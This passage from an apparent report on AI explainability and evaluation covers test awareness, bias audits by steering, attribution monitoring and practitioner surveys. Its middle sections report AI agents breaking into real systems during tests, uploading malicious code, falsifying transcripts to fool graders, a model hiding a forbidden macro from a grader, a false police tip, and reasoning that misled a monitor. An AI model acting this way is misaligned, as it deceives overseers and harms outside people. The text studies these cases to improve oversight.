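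These figures are more useful for comparing evaluations than as absolute rates. The researchers chose the 5 percent cutoff because 2 of 50 real coding sessions (4 percent), both about designing evaluations, also counted as aware. But with only 50 sessions, the true background rate could be from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so an evaluation just above 5 percent may not differ from real use. The method also misses cases. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because the 50 tokens it examines are a small part of a long response.

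Even so, without the readings a tester could easily have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often than its predecessor, because it mentioned them less often. According to the card, other analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic that the test results weren't much affected yet. He predicted that later Opus models would get better at recognising tests and mention it less.

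The later cards only partly match that prediction. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. An automated audit indicated the opposite, but Anthropic judged the audit to be wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 also mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models. Its activations largely separated evaluations from real use, but awareness of being tested had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. The effect may be larger in some models. The technology website allthings.how reports that suppressing evaluation awareness in Opus 4.7 increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

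A model can also respond to the prospect of being graded. During training, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (small stored programs) in a task. It used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to the line as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Readings of its activations indicate that it recognises these actions as transgressions while it carries them out.

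The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on white-box analysis, grader awareness and how far the model can control its written reasoning. It also reports tests by two outside evaluators, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. But all the suppression results above come from one company testing its own models. Anthropic suspects that evaluation awareness affects other developers' models too, and repeating the experiment at another laboratory would be the best way to find out.

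### Did the readings change a release decision?

The readings changed how Anthropic interpreted its tests, but there is little sign that they changed any release decision. Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 at release as very likely one of the most trustworthy systems so far. It kept its risk assessment for Opus 4.8 at "very low" even though the model mentioned tests more often. For Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties.

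In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. No reading of activations had changed the rating before then. Evaluation awareness led Anthropic to withhold most results from one set of extreme scenarios in the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the evidence for that awareness came from what the model wrote.

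Corroboration still has some value if the test could have contradicted the claim. If suppression had raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of harmful actions from zero to 60 percent, Anthropic could hardly have called the model trustworthy. But nobody outside the company knows what result would have stopped the release. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that the card doesn't make clear how high a result on the biology tests would have crossed the next risk threshold.

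A developer could solve this by setting a pass mark before the test, as the bank did for its loan explanations. If the rule were to delay release when suppression raised the rate of harmful actions above 5 percent in any scenario, Sonnet 4.5 would have failed on the honeypots. The developer could still argue that honeypots are too artificial to count, but it would have to do so in public.

### Planted traits and the Pando test

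The system cards can't establish how well the methods work, so researchers test them by planting a hidden trait in a model, much as testers plant a shortcut, and seeing whether an auditor can find it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scores its answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because its training texts described a scoring bias in favour of chocolate. An auditing agent won only if it found the root cause of the model's odd habits, which was that the model had learned in training that these biases were a documented phenomenon.

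Agents with a natural language autoencoder and permission to talk to the model could find the cause without seeing any training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Agents that could search only the early training texts also did well, and adding the natural language autoencoder didn't improve their results. The natural language autoencoder also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits.

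The result depended on some favourable choices. An autoencoder that read a later layer of the model didn't produce the telltale terms. The researchers also expanded the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the original rules undervalued it. That change may be fair, but it favours the tool they were testing. The game also involved only one planted model.

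*Pando* is a much larger test and includes the comparison the auditing game lacks. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small open model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed its own hidden rule, which used one to four of the ten. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation that cited irrelevant information, and a third learned no explanation.

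The auditor, a language model, received ten of a copy's decisions and the output of at most one tool. It wrote a rule, and a second language model used that rule to predict the copy's other decisions. One tool was simple questioning, in which the researchers gave the copy its own answer followed by "because" and let it continue. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
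|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's answer to "because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing (following influence between features) | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Questioning worked best when the copies explained themselves truthfully. The gradient methods beat it only when explanations were absent or false, and false explanations made the auditor perform slightly worse than with no tool. Relevance patching's results hardly varied between these three situations, which is a good argument for using it, since a tester usually doesn't know which one applies.

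This is probably because gradients measure how strongly each input affects the decision. Scores from the other internal tools mostly reflected which piece of information was present, or showed little pattern. Relevance patching also identified the right inputs much better than its accuracy suggests, because the auditor still had to guess thresholds, such as how much horsepower was enough. When a rule used four inputs, no method predicted more than 61 percent of decisions correctly.

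Looking inside the copies helps less than the table suggests. Zhong and colleagues also wrote an ordinary program that searches for rules consistent with the ten decisions. It had no access to the copies' internals or explanations, but it scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent, almost as good as relevance patching when explanations were false. They wrote the program knowing what form the hidden rules took, which gave it an advantage. A tester with a good guess about the form of a rule may get most of the same benefit by analysing decisions more carefully.

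### How the planted models affect the result

Planting a trait can damage a model, and a tool may then fail because of the damage. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the released Pando copies. In general conversation, the copies scored 86 percent of the original model's level, but they scored only 47 percent on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. In the team's example, a copy gave no reasons when asked for them.

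Wang's team retrained the 80 copies with a gentler method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another instead of imitating a single answer. The copies regained much of their general ability, and those that regained the most also became easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates an activation into the words it makes likely. Pando had found the logit lens no better than no tool, possibly in part because the copies were damaged. The evidence is only a correlation and doesn't extend to the other internal tools.

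The results for the medical models were more mixed. The team audited 163 of them three times each, with and without internal tools. All three internal tools helped the auditor with the race bias. For the age bias, steering the model towards honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Models that stayed closer to the original revealed more about the race bias but less about the gender bias, so a more realistic model isn't always easier to audit.

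To validate a tool this way, a tester should plant the trait in a copy of the model due for release, then check that the copy still converses and reasons like the original. Otherwise the tool's results on the copy may be poor evidence of how well it works on the real model.

### Auditing for bias by steering

The bank wants to know specifically whether its language model treats men and women differently. It can change the stated gender in each file and compare the results. But a model can also infer gender from a name, a job or a turn of phrase, and the bank can't list every such clue.

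In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) change the gender inside the model instead. They first use sentences that describe men and women to find a direction for gender. They remove explicit mentions of gender from each file and cancel any remaining gender signal in the activation. Then they steer in equal steps from −1 (fully masculine) to +1 (fully feminine) and record the output at each step. The slope of a straight line fitted to the results is the model's sensitivity to gender. An auditor can set a limit for this sensitivity in advance.

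The test used 1,000 loan applicants from a German data set and asked four models for the probability that each applicant was a bad credit risk. The table gives the effect in percentage points, and a negative number means the models rated women as safer.

| Model | Changing the stated gender | Steering | Steering, direction from other texts | Adding strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
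| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 | −1.8 |

For Llama, the obvious test would have missed most of the bias. The last column is the important check because it uses only ordinary changes to the text. It confirms that a model can react much more strongly to gender when names imply it than when the text states it. For Fin-Llama3, a version of Llama trained on financial texts, the obvious test gave the wrong direction for the bias.

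The names in that column belong almost entirely to one sex. When the researchers included every name that is at least 90 percent male or female, Llama's gap shrank from 4.3 points to 1.3. Steering to the extremes may therefore overstate the difference that typical applicants would experience. The slope also depends on how the auditor scales the direction, so it can't be compared directly with a gap between two groups of people.

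The method is less convincing on an invented court task, where models decided whether to convict a defendant based on a single sentence of speech. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, steering towards "Black" raised convictions by 19.7 points when the direction came from one set of texts and by 4.6 points when it came from another, whereas stating the defendant's race lowered convictions of Black defendants by 14.7 points relative to white ones. The researchers point out that the two directions came from different layers of the model, but an auditor who had used only one would not have known how much the result depended on that choice. The researchers did not repeat the name check on this task.

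The bank could use steering to decide which text changes to test, and report a bias only when the text changes confirm it. If steering shows a strong effect of gender but changing the stated gender doesn't, the next step is to swap first names in real files and count how many recommendations change.

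## Explanations after deployment: monitoring and investigating failures

Tests before release cover one version of a model and the cases its testers thought to try. After release, the model's inputs change, and eventually it gives an answer that somebody has to account for, perhaps a year later. An investigator can explain that answer only if the operator kept enough information to reproduce it.

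### What to record

For the bank's simple loan model, the log required by the contract is enough, as long as it also records the reference applicant used for each explanation. The log must contain the inputs that reached the model. If an applicant writes $20,000 on the form and faulty software passes $2,000 to the model, a log of the forms won't reveal the error.

The bank needs to keep every old version of this model in working order, or have the supplier do so. It can then recreate the model's internal state by running the same version on the same inputs, so it doesn't need to store that state.

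Other systems need a fuller log. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the bank has to save the text the model produced. A drone's tracking software carries information from one video frame to the next, and the drone has to save that information too. An agent (a language model that acts through software tools) may read web pages that change before anyone investigates, so its log should include what each tool returned and when.

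### What recording costs

An operator who keeps a language model's weights and the text it processed can recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences, for the few files that need an investigation, instead of storing them for every file. If a model has 80 layers and each produces 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, the activations take 1.3 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a 10,000-token loan file. The text of that file takes about 40 kilobytes.

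Video is harder to store because an hour of uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames a second fills about 670 gigabytes. Compression reduces the size but changes the pixels, so a brittle detector may give a different answer on the compressed copy. The drone could keep overwriting its recording and save an uncompressed minute when the operator overrules the detector or the detector's confidence drops. It should also save some minutes at random, because a confident mistake that nobody notices would not trigger a save.

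Computing explanations while a drone is in flight uses power. If one run of the drone's detector takes 0.1 joule, a heatmap that needs 1,000 runs takes 100 joules. Computing one heatmap per second would draw 100 watts, about what a small drone needs to stay in the air, so it makes more sense to record the frames and compute the heatmaps after landing.

The loan log also contains people's incomes, debts and addresses, and it records how each officer decides. The bank can protect this information by storing names separately, restricting access and setting a deletion date. But if most defaults happen in the second year of a loan, a bank that deletes the log after one year will lose it before anyone knows which decisions to investigate.

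### Attributions as an early warning

The bank learns whether it was right to lend only when borrowers repay or default, but it can see how much each input contributed to a score on the day the application is scored. If the average contributions shift while the model stays the same, the applications must have changed in a way that affects the scores.

Suppose the bank gets 250 applications a week. In a normal week, 25 applicants have a high-risk postcode, and 10 of them also have high debt. Postcode contributes 25 points for those 10 applicants, 20 points for the other 15 and nothing for everyone else, so its average contribution is

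$$\frac{10 \times 25 + 15 \times 20}{250} = 2.2$$

Then an update to the application form drops the first digit of some postcodes, and the model treats the damaged ones as high-risk. Now 50 applicants appear to have a high-risk postcode, 20 of them with high debt, and the average contribution doubles to 4.4.

Individual contributions have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, so chance moves the weekly average by about 6.6/√250, or 0.42 points. If the bank sets an alarm at three times that distance from normal, it goes off when the average rises above 3.5 points. The damaged postcodes trigger it in the first week, whereas default figures would take a year or more to reveal the problem.

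The bank could have caught this fault by counting high-risk postcodes, without computing Shapley values. Attributions are more useful when a model has fifty inputs, because they hardly change when inputs that the model barely uses shift. They can also reveal changes that cancel out in the average score, such as postcode adding 2.2 points more while income adds 2.2 less.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. Checking three inputs every week makes 156 checks a year. If the alarm is set at two standard errors, chance alone would trigger it about seven times a year. At three standard errors, false alarms would fall to one every two or three years, but with fifty inputs there would again be about seven a year.

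Some alarms detect a real change that does no harm. If the bank opens a branch in a poor district, postcode contributions rise even if the model is as accurate as before. More seriously, monitoring attributions can fail to reveal a loss of accuracy. In a recession, people with the same incomes and debts default more often, but the inputs and their contributions look the same, so the bank still has to check the repayment records when they arrive.

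It also has to keep the reference fixed. If it used each week's applicants as that week's reference, every input's average Shapley value would be zero, whatever had changed.

### From an alarm to a cause

After an alarm, a complaint or a crash, investigators preserve the record, reproduce the behaviour, propose causes, test each cause by changing something, and add the failure to the test suite. The Department of Defense guidebook applies a taxonomy for AI hazard analysis to failures of self-driving cars. Sorting failures by type is useful for these cars because faults in different components can lead to the same kind of crash.

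Suppose a car brakes too late for someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Investigators copy the logs and block software updates, which could replace the version that failed. Then they replay the recorded sensor data through that version. If it brakes late in only one replay out of ten, they need many replays to compare possible causes.

Suppose a self-driving car brakes too late for a pedestrian. The camera may have missed the person, the vision model may have mislabelled them, the tracking software may have predicted the wrong path, or the planning software may have delayed the brakes. In the log, the label keeps switching between "bicycle" and "unknown object", so the investigators replay the scene with the label held at "pedestrian". If the car now brakes in time, the mislabelling was a cause. If it still brakes late, there is at least one fault elsewhere.

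A heatmap can suggest what to test next. If it highlights the bicycle's wheels, the investigators can edit the bicycle out of the frames and check whether the label settles on "pedestrian".

The replay is accurate only until the car behaves differently than it did in the original drive. If it brakes earlier, for example, its sensors would receive different input from then on, so a simulator has to generate that input. Testers then add the scene to the test suite, along with variations that include, for example, people with pushchairs or wheelchairs.

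### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from two companies got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. As with a failure after deployment, investigators had to work out from logs why the agents had acted as they did.

OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed had led to break-ins at three organisations. In each run, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open.

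The review missed a fourth incident because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. In September, Anthropic described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to review.

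### Why the models carried on

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models' written reasoning treated the outside systems as part of the exercise. In September it revised this judgement and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their own statements.

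The best evidence for the new judgement comes from rerunning the models on edited transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and its reasoning mentioned that the company was real. Anthropic changed what the model saw and measured how often it still acted against the company, including by just reading pages:

| Change to the transcript | Still acted against the company |
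|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence about permission made a large difference. The model had apparently acted as if it had permission, without checking.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79 percent of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1 percent. Part of this gap may be due to the method, because the copies had to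 answer a direct question that the original was never asked.

The reruns are more convincing. Stronger evidence of a real system, given just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of reruns in which the model mentioned that the system might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of reruns, with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the model had reached the public internet stopped the upload by the original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and was reckless in pursuing its task.

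A third model, an internal research prototype, had stopped by itself after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic had found this encouraging. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. It might have stopped later in the others, but this behaviour was much less dependable than it had looked from the original transcript.

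Descriptions of the model's activations added less. In 44 of the 234 actions (19 percent) where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, a description of its activations suggested that the environment was real. Such descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Comparing them with descriptions from runs that really were simulated would help show how much of the 19 percent is noise.

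The written reasoning also misled a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. For the research prototype, however, the monitor depended on the reasoning, because the model described the harm there. Operators should therefore run such monitors both with and without the reasoning.

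### Records the agents could alter

The OpenAI investigation was harder, partly because agents had tampered with the records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that agents had set up without permission. They describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

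Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The investigators examined the agents' reasoning and traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contain false records of actions. The investigators found only obvious, small trials, but they can't rule out subtler falsifications. A safer log would record commands and network traffic from outside any machine the agents can control.

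The transcripts also had gaps and didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could use the same check as long as they have a second record to compare with the first.

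No one could have read this much material in six days, so the team used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze it. The model, which was also one of the two involved in the attack, made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

### What the inquiries could not settle

Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, so they couldn't rerun it on edited transcripts. Their account of its motives relies mainly on its reasoning and messages, and a model's reasoning had misled Anthropic in July. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover this and to establish whether the developer's fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months.

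Anthropic examined training and found no single root cause. It suspects that flawed training tasks rewarded cheating. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company deliberately trained to cheat attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of the regular models tested did so. This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, but does not seem to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

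It is also uncertain how much newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, which had a separate incident with Mythos 5, disagrees with Anthropic about why newer models behave better. The possible reasons are better training and awareness of being tested.

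### Which test procedures changed

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to finish.

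Every prompt should now state which systems are in scope and give limits as instructions. If someone misconfigures the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. The reruns support putting limits in the prompt, but also show that the effect of these limits fades. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, and in 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

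Testers could also give agents a reliable way to quit. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit its task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running. When Anthropic offered the research prototype a way to quit without penalty, the prototype quit within four turns of losing its target in every rerun.

Anthropic has added three scenarios based on the incidents to its pre-release tests: an exercise with no permitted solution, tasks that tempt a model to leave its test environment, and a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. These might not catch a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases with minimal real-world impact, including one where a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

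Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police tip form to send an invented tip about an unsolved killing. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip. It has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

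## What practitioners report, and how it reaches evaluation standards

Trials and incident investigations cover only a small part of the work people do with explanations, and interviews and surveys cover some of the rest. Three of the five studies below recorded which methods people used, and attributions were the most common in each. Many practitioners have no settled way to check an explanation, and the studies give different impressions of whether the methods are good enough.

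*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with people mostly from member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) draws on conversations with people who work on text-processing systems, and *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) draws on conversations with people in finance. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of researchers and practitioners about a recent project. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) examines how people judge explanations when there are thousands of them.

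| Study | Sample | Method | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | About 50 people at about 30 organisations | Interviews of up to two hours | Partnership members |
| Dhaini and colleagues | 15 people in nine countries, a third of them academics | Interviews, December 2023 to September 2024 | People already working on explanations |
| Evite and colleagues | 20 people | Interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, April to November 2025 | European institutions |
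| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 34 people | Questionnaire | People who found explanations useful |
| Hossain and colleagues | 9 people, five of them research scientists at large technology companies | Interviews of 30 to 45 minutes | Researchers |

None of these studies used a random sample. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, and 14 agreed to talk. In the survey, 3 of the 34 respondents named compliance with regulations as a goal. Even if those 34 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 2 to 24 percent. The studies are good evidence that a problem exists somewhere, but they can't provide a reliable estimate of how common it is. Evite and colleagues add that interviews can miss "silent failures", such as projects a company dropped without telling anyone.

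### Explanations for engineers

Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations mostly went to the engineers who had built the model, and that these engineers used them to look for mistakes before release. The study lists eight examples of explanations in use. Five were for engineers, three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none was for the people the decisions affected.

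The organisations had several reasons for this. Explanations often contradicted what experts in the field believed, so some organisations wanted a person to vet the explanations first. Some explanations took too long to compute, and some could leak private training data. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), which reports on a follow-up workshop with policymakers and companies, also concluded that explanations weren't making models transparent to outsiders.

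One company in the study, which explains credit models for lenders, hoped to show explanations to borrowers eventually. Its format gives each input's share of the decision as a percentage, such as 55 percent for age. That percentage depends on the comparison used, which a borrower who sees only the percentage can't tell. For the imaginary bank's applicant, postcode contributed 25 of 50 points, or 50 percent. Measured against a reference applicant with the same debt, it contributed 30 of 40 points, or 75 percent.

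By 2025, some of the financial firms were presenting explanations to business staff, though not always successfully. A developer at one bank showed colleagues plots of Shapley values for a credit model, but they couldn't read them. They were used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights in a simple formula. The developer ended up sorting the inputs by hand according to whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex. Another participant used a language model to turn Shapley values into sentences. A third warned that such text can have little to do with the actual input, and thought people had to keep checking it by hand.

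### Which methods people keep

Shapley values were the most common kind of attribution in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews. Among the 15 people who worked on text, eight used SHAP and seven used LIME. In the survey, 24 of 34 people used attributions, but they named 16 different techniques.

A method's popularity is weak evidence of its quality. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people why they had chosen their method, 18 cited easy implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research.

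The reasons for giving up on a method are more informative. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. It tried influence functions, which estimate how much an output would change if one training example counted for more. The calculation was too slow, and many of the customers it identified were unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium. Over half of the organisations in the study preferred influence functions for this kind of question, but only one had deployed them.

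A company that detects drivers' facial expressions found heatmaps useful on small sets of videos. The heatmaps showed, for example, that a detector for raised cheeks was responding to the mouth. But the company had 100 million frames, and averaging heatmaps across videos produced nothing meaningful. It considered grouping similar heatmaps, as SpRAy does, but people would still have had to label the groups.

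The company that explains credit models preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations clashed with human intuition. This is a weak reason to reject a method, since a surprising explanation may be true. A better reason, which Bhatt and colleagues also mention, is that LIME's random sampling can make its explanations unstable.

People who work on text also depend on some software libraries that are no longer maintained, and the usual attribution methods need too much computation for large language models. Most of their projects classified text, a task that suits SHAP and LIME much better than generating a page of prose does.

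The studies report different levels of satisfaction with the methods. Eleven of the 15 people interviewed about text found their methods insufficient for their goals, while 26 of the 34 survey respondents reported that explanations had helped moderately or significantly. These findings can both be true, because a method can help and still fall short of what someone needs. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

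### How practitioners check explanations

In the survey, 15 of the 34 people compared explanations with expert knowledge, which was the most common check. Thirteen ran sanity checks, 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a study with users. Eight either didn't check fidelity or assumed it. Fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge.

Bhatt and colleagues found the same reliance on experts. Organisations generally treated expert judgement as the right answer, and many saw a close match between explanations and that judgement as the key to success. At lenders, risk analysts reviewed a model's Shapley values before launch to check that it used the same features a person would. This review can expose a shortcut, but it tests the explanation's plausibility rather than its fidelity to the model.

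The three examples that served people other than engineers used a different check, completeness, which tests whether the attributions add up to the output. Any correct calculation of Shapley values passes it. The bank's contributions of 10, 15 and 25 points add up to 50, and would still do so if somebody swapped the labels for income and postcode.

People use automated judges when they have thousands of written explanations to evaluate. Hossain and colleagues' industry participants almost always used them for open-ended text, because they needed results quickly and could rarely afford human ratings. Academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One professor typically has people rate a small part of the data and compares their ratings with the automated scores. Three of the nine participants had never had to evaluate explanations and drew on similar work, such as judging translations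 or summaries.

Several participants found the scores hard to interpret. One wanted the system to explain how it had arrived at a score, and another trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgement. Hossain's team built a tool that displays the spread of scores and the evidence behind each one. In a trial with 16 people, participants identified more possible problems using the tool than using a spreadsheet-like display.

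One of the tool's measures, "visual fidelity", is the share of an explanation's claims about a picture that a second model confirms by looking at the picture. Most of the literature uses "fidelity" differently. Under this measure, if an explanation for the truck detector mentions a cargo bed and the truck has one, the claim counts as correct, even if the detector relied on the road.

Researchers report testing fidelity more often than practitioners do. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 papers on explanations from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 56 percent of the papers claimed to test fidelity and 11 percent included a user study. These figures are rough, because people who checked 25 of the model's answers agreed with 88 percent of them.

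### Debugging and compliance

Eighteen of the 34 survey respondents wanted explanations for debugging, while three mentioned compliance. But compliance comes first in finance, where one participant, who certifies AI systems, reported that a system without explainability would not get approval. Some of the other participants ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted.

The difference probably comes from who the respondents were. Researchers can choose projects that no regulator will look at, which banks usually can't do. It also depends on whether anyone asks how a model works, and a software vendor active in Asia told Evite's team that regulators there rarely did.

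The reason for using an explanation affects how much harm a false one can do. An engineer who follows a misleading heatmap may lose an afternoon, but will notice the error when editing the picture doesn't change the output. If a compliance officer files a misleading explanation and the auditor finds it convincing, nobody has a reason to run that test. Some of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees had seen explainability become a checkbox after executives promoted it.

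Compliance does have the advantage of creating a record. The participant who certifies systems wants an audit trail readable at several levels of detail. A customer might learn only that their balance was too low, while an auditor could trace the decision back through each technical step. Engineers seldom need to write that much down when debugging.

### Who writes the standards

A standard could save the bank a lot of work, because the bank's contract could cite a test that a committee had already agreed on. The closest candidate is TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It is a technical specification, which ranks below their full standards. The newest text is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced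 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which connects government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

| Text | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published in September 2025 | Explanation methods and where to use them |
| IEEE 7001 | Published in 2022 | Levels of transparency for autonomous systems |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | Safety arguments for self-driving vehicles and similar products |
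| European standards for the AI Act | In preparation | Several subjects, including transparency and human oversight |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft released for comment in early 2026 | Automated benchmark tests of language models |
| NAAIMES document | Published in July 2026 | Automated tests of language models by outside evaluators |

National standards bodies send experts to the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, and the American body, ANSI, runs the subcommittee's secretariat. In Britain, BSI assigns the specification to committee ART/1 and accepts comments on draft standards through its website or by email. A loan officer who knew about a draft could therefore comment on it. Committee work is usually unpaid, which favours people whose employers give them time for it. The finished specification costs 204 Swiss francs on ISO/IEC's website.

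UL 4600 has the most direct rule on learning from the field. It requires developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough. They must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption in that argument, collect them during use, and correct the safety case if they reveal one. If a safety case relies on heatmaps to argue that a car recognises pedestrians by their shape, a crash in which the pedestrian's label kept switching to "bicycle" would count against it. This feedback changes the safety case for one product, but the standard itself changes only when somebody proposes new wording and the responsible panel accepts it.

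IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency for five groups of people, including users and accident investigators. One level for users requires a function that explains, on request, the system's most recent action. A tester can easily confirm that the function exists, but needs fidelity checks like those described earlier to find out whether its explanations are true.

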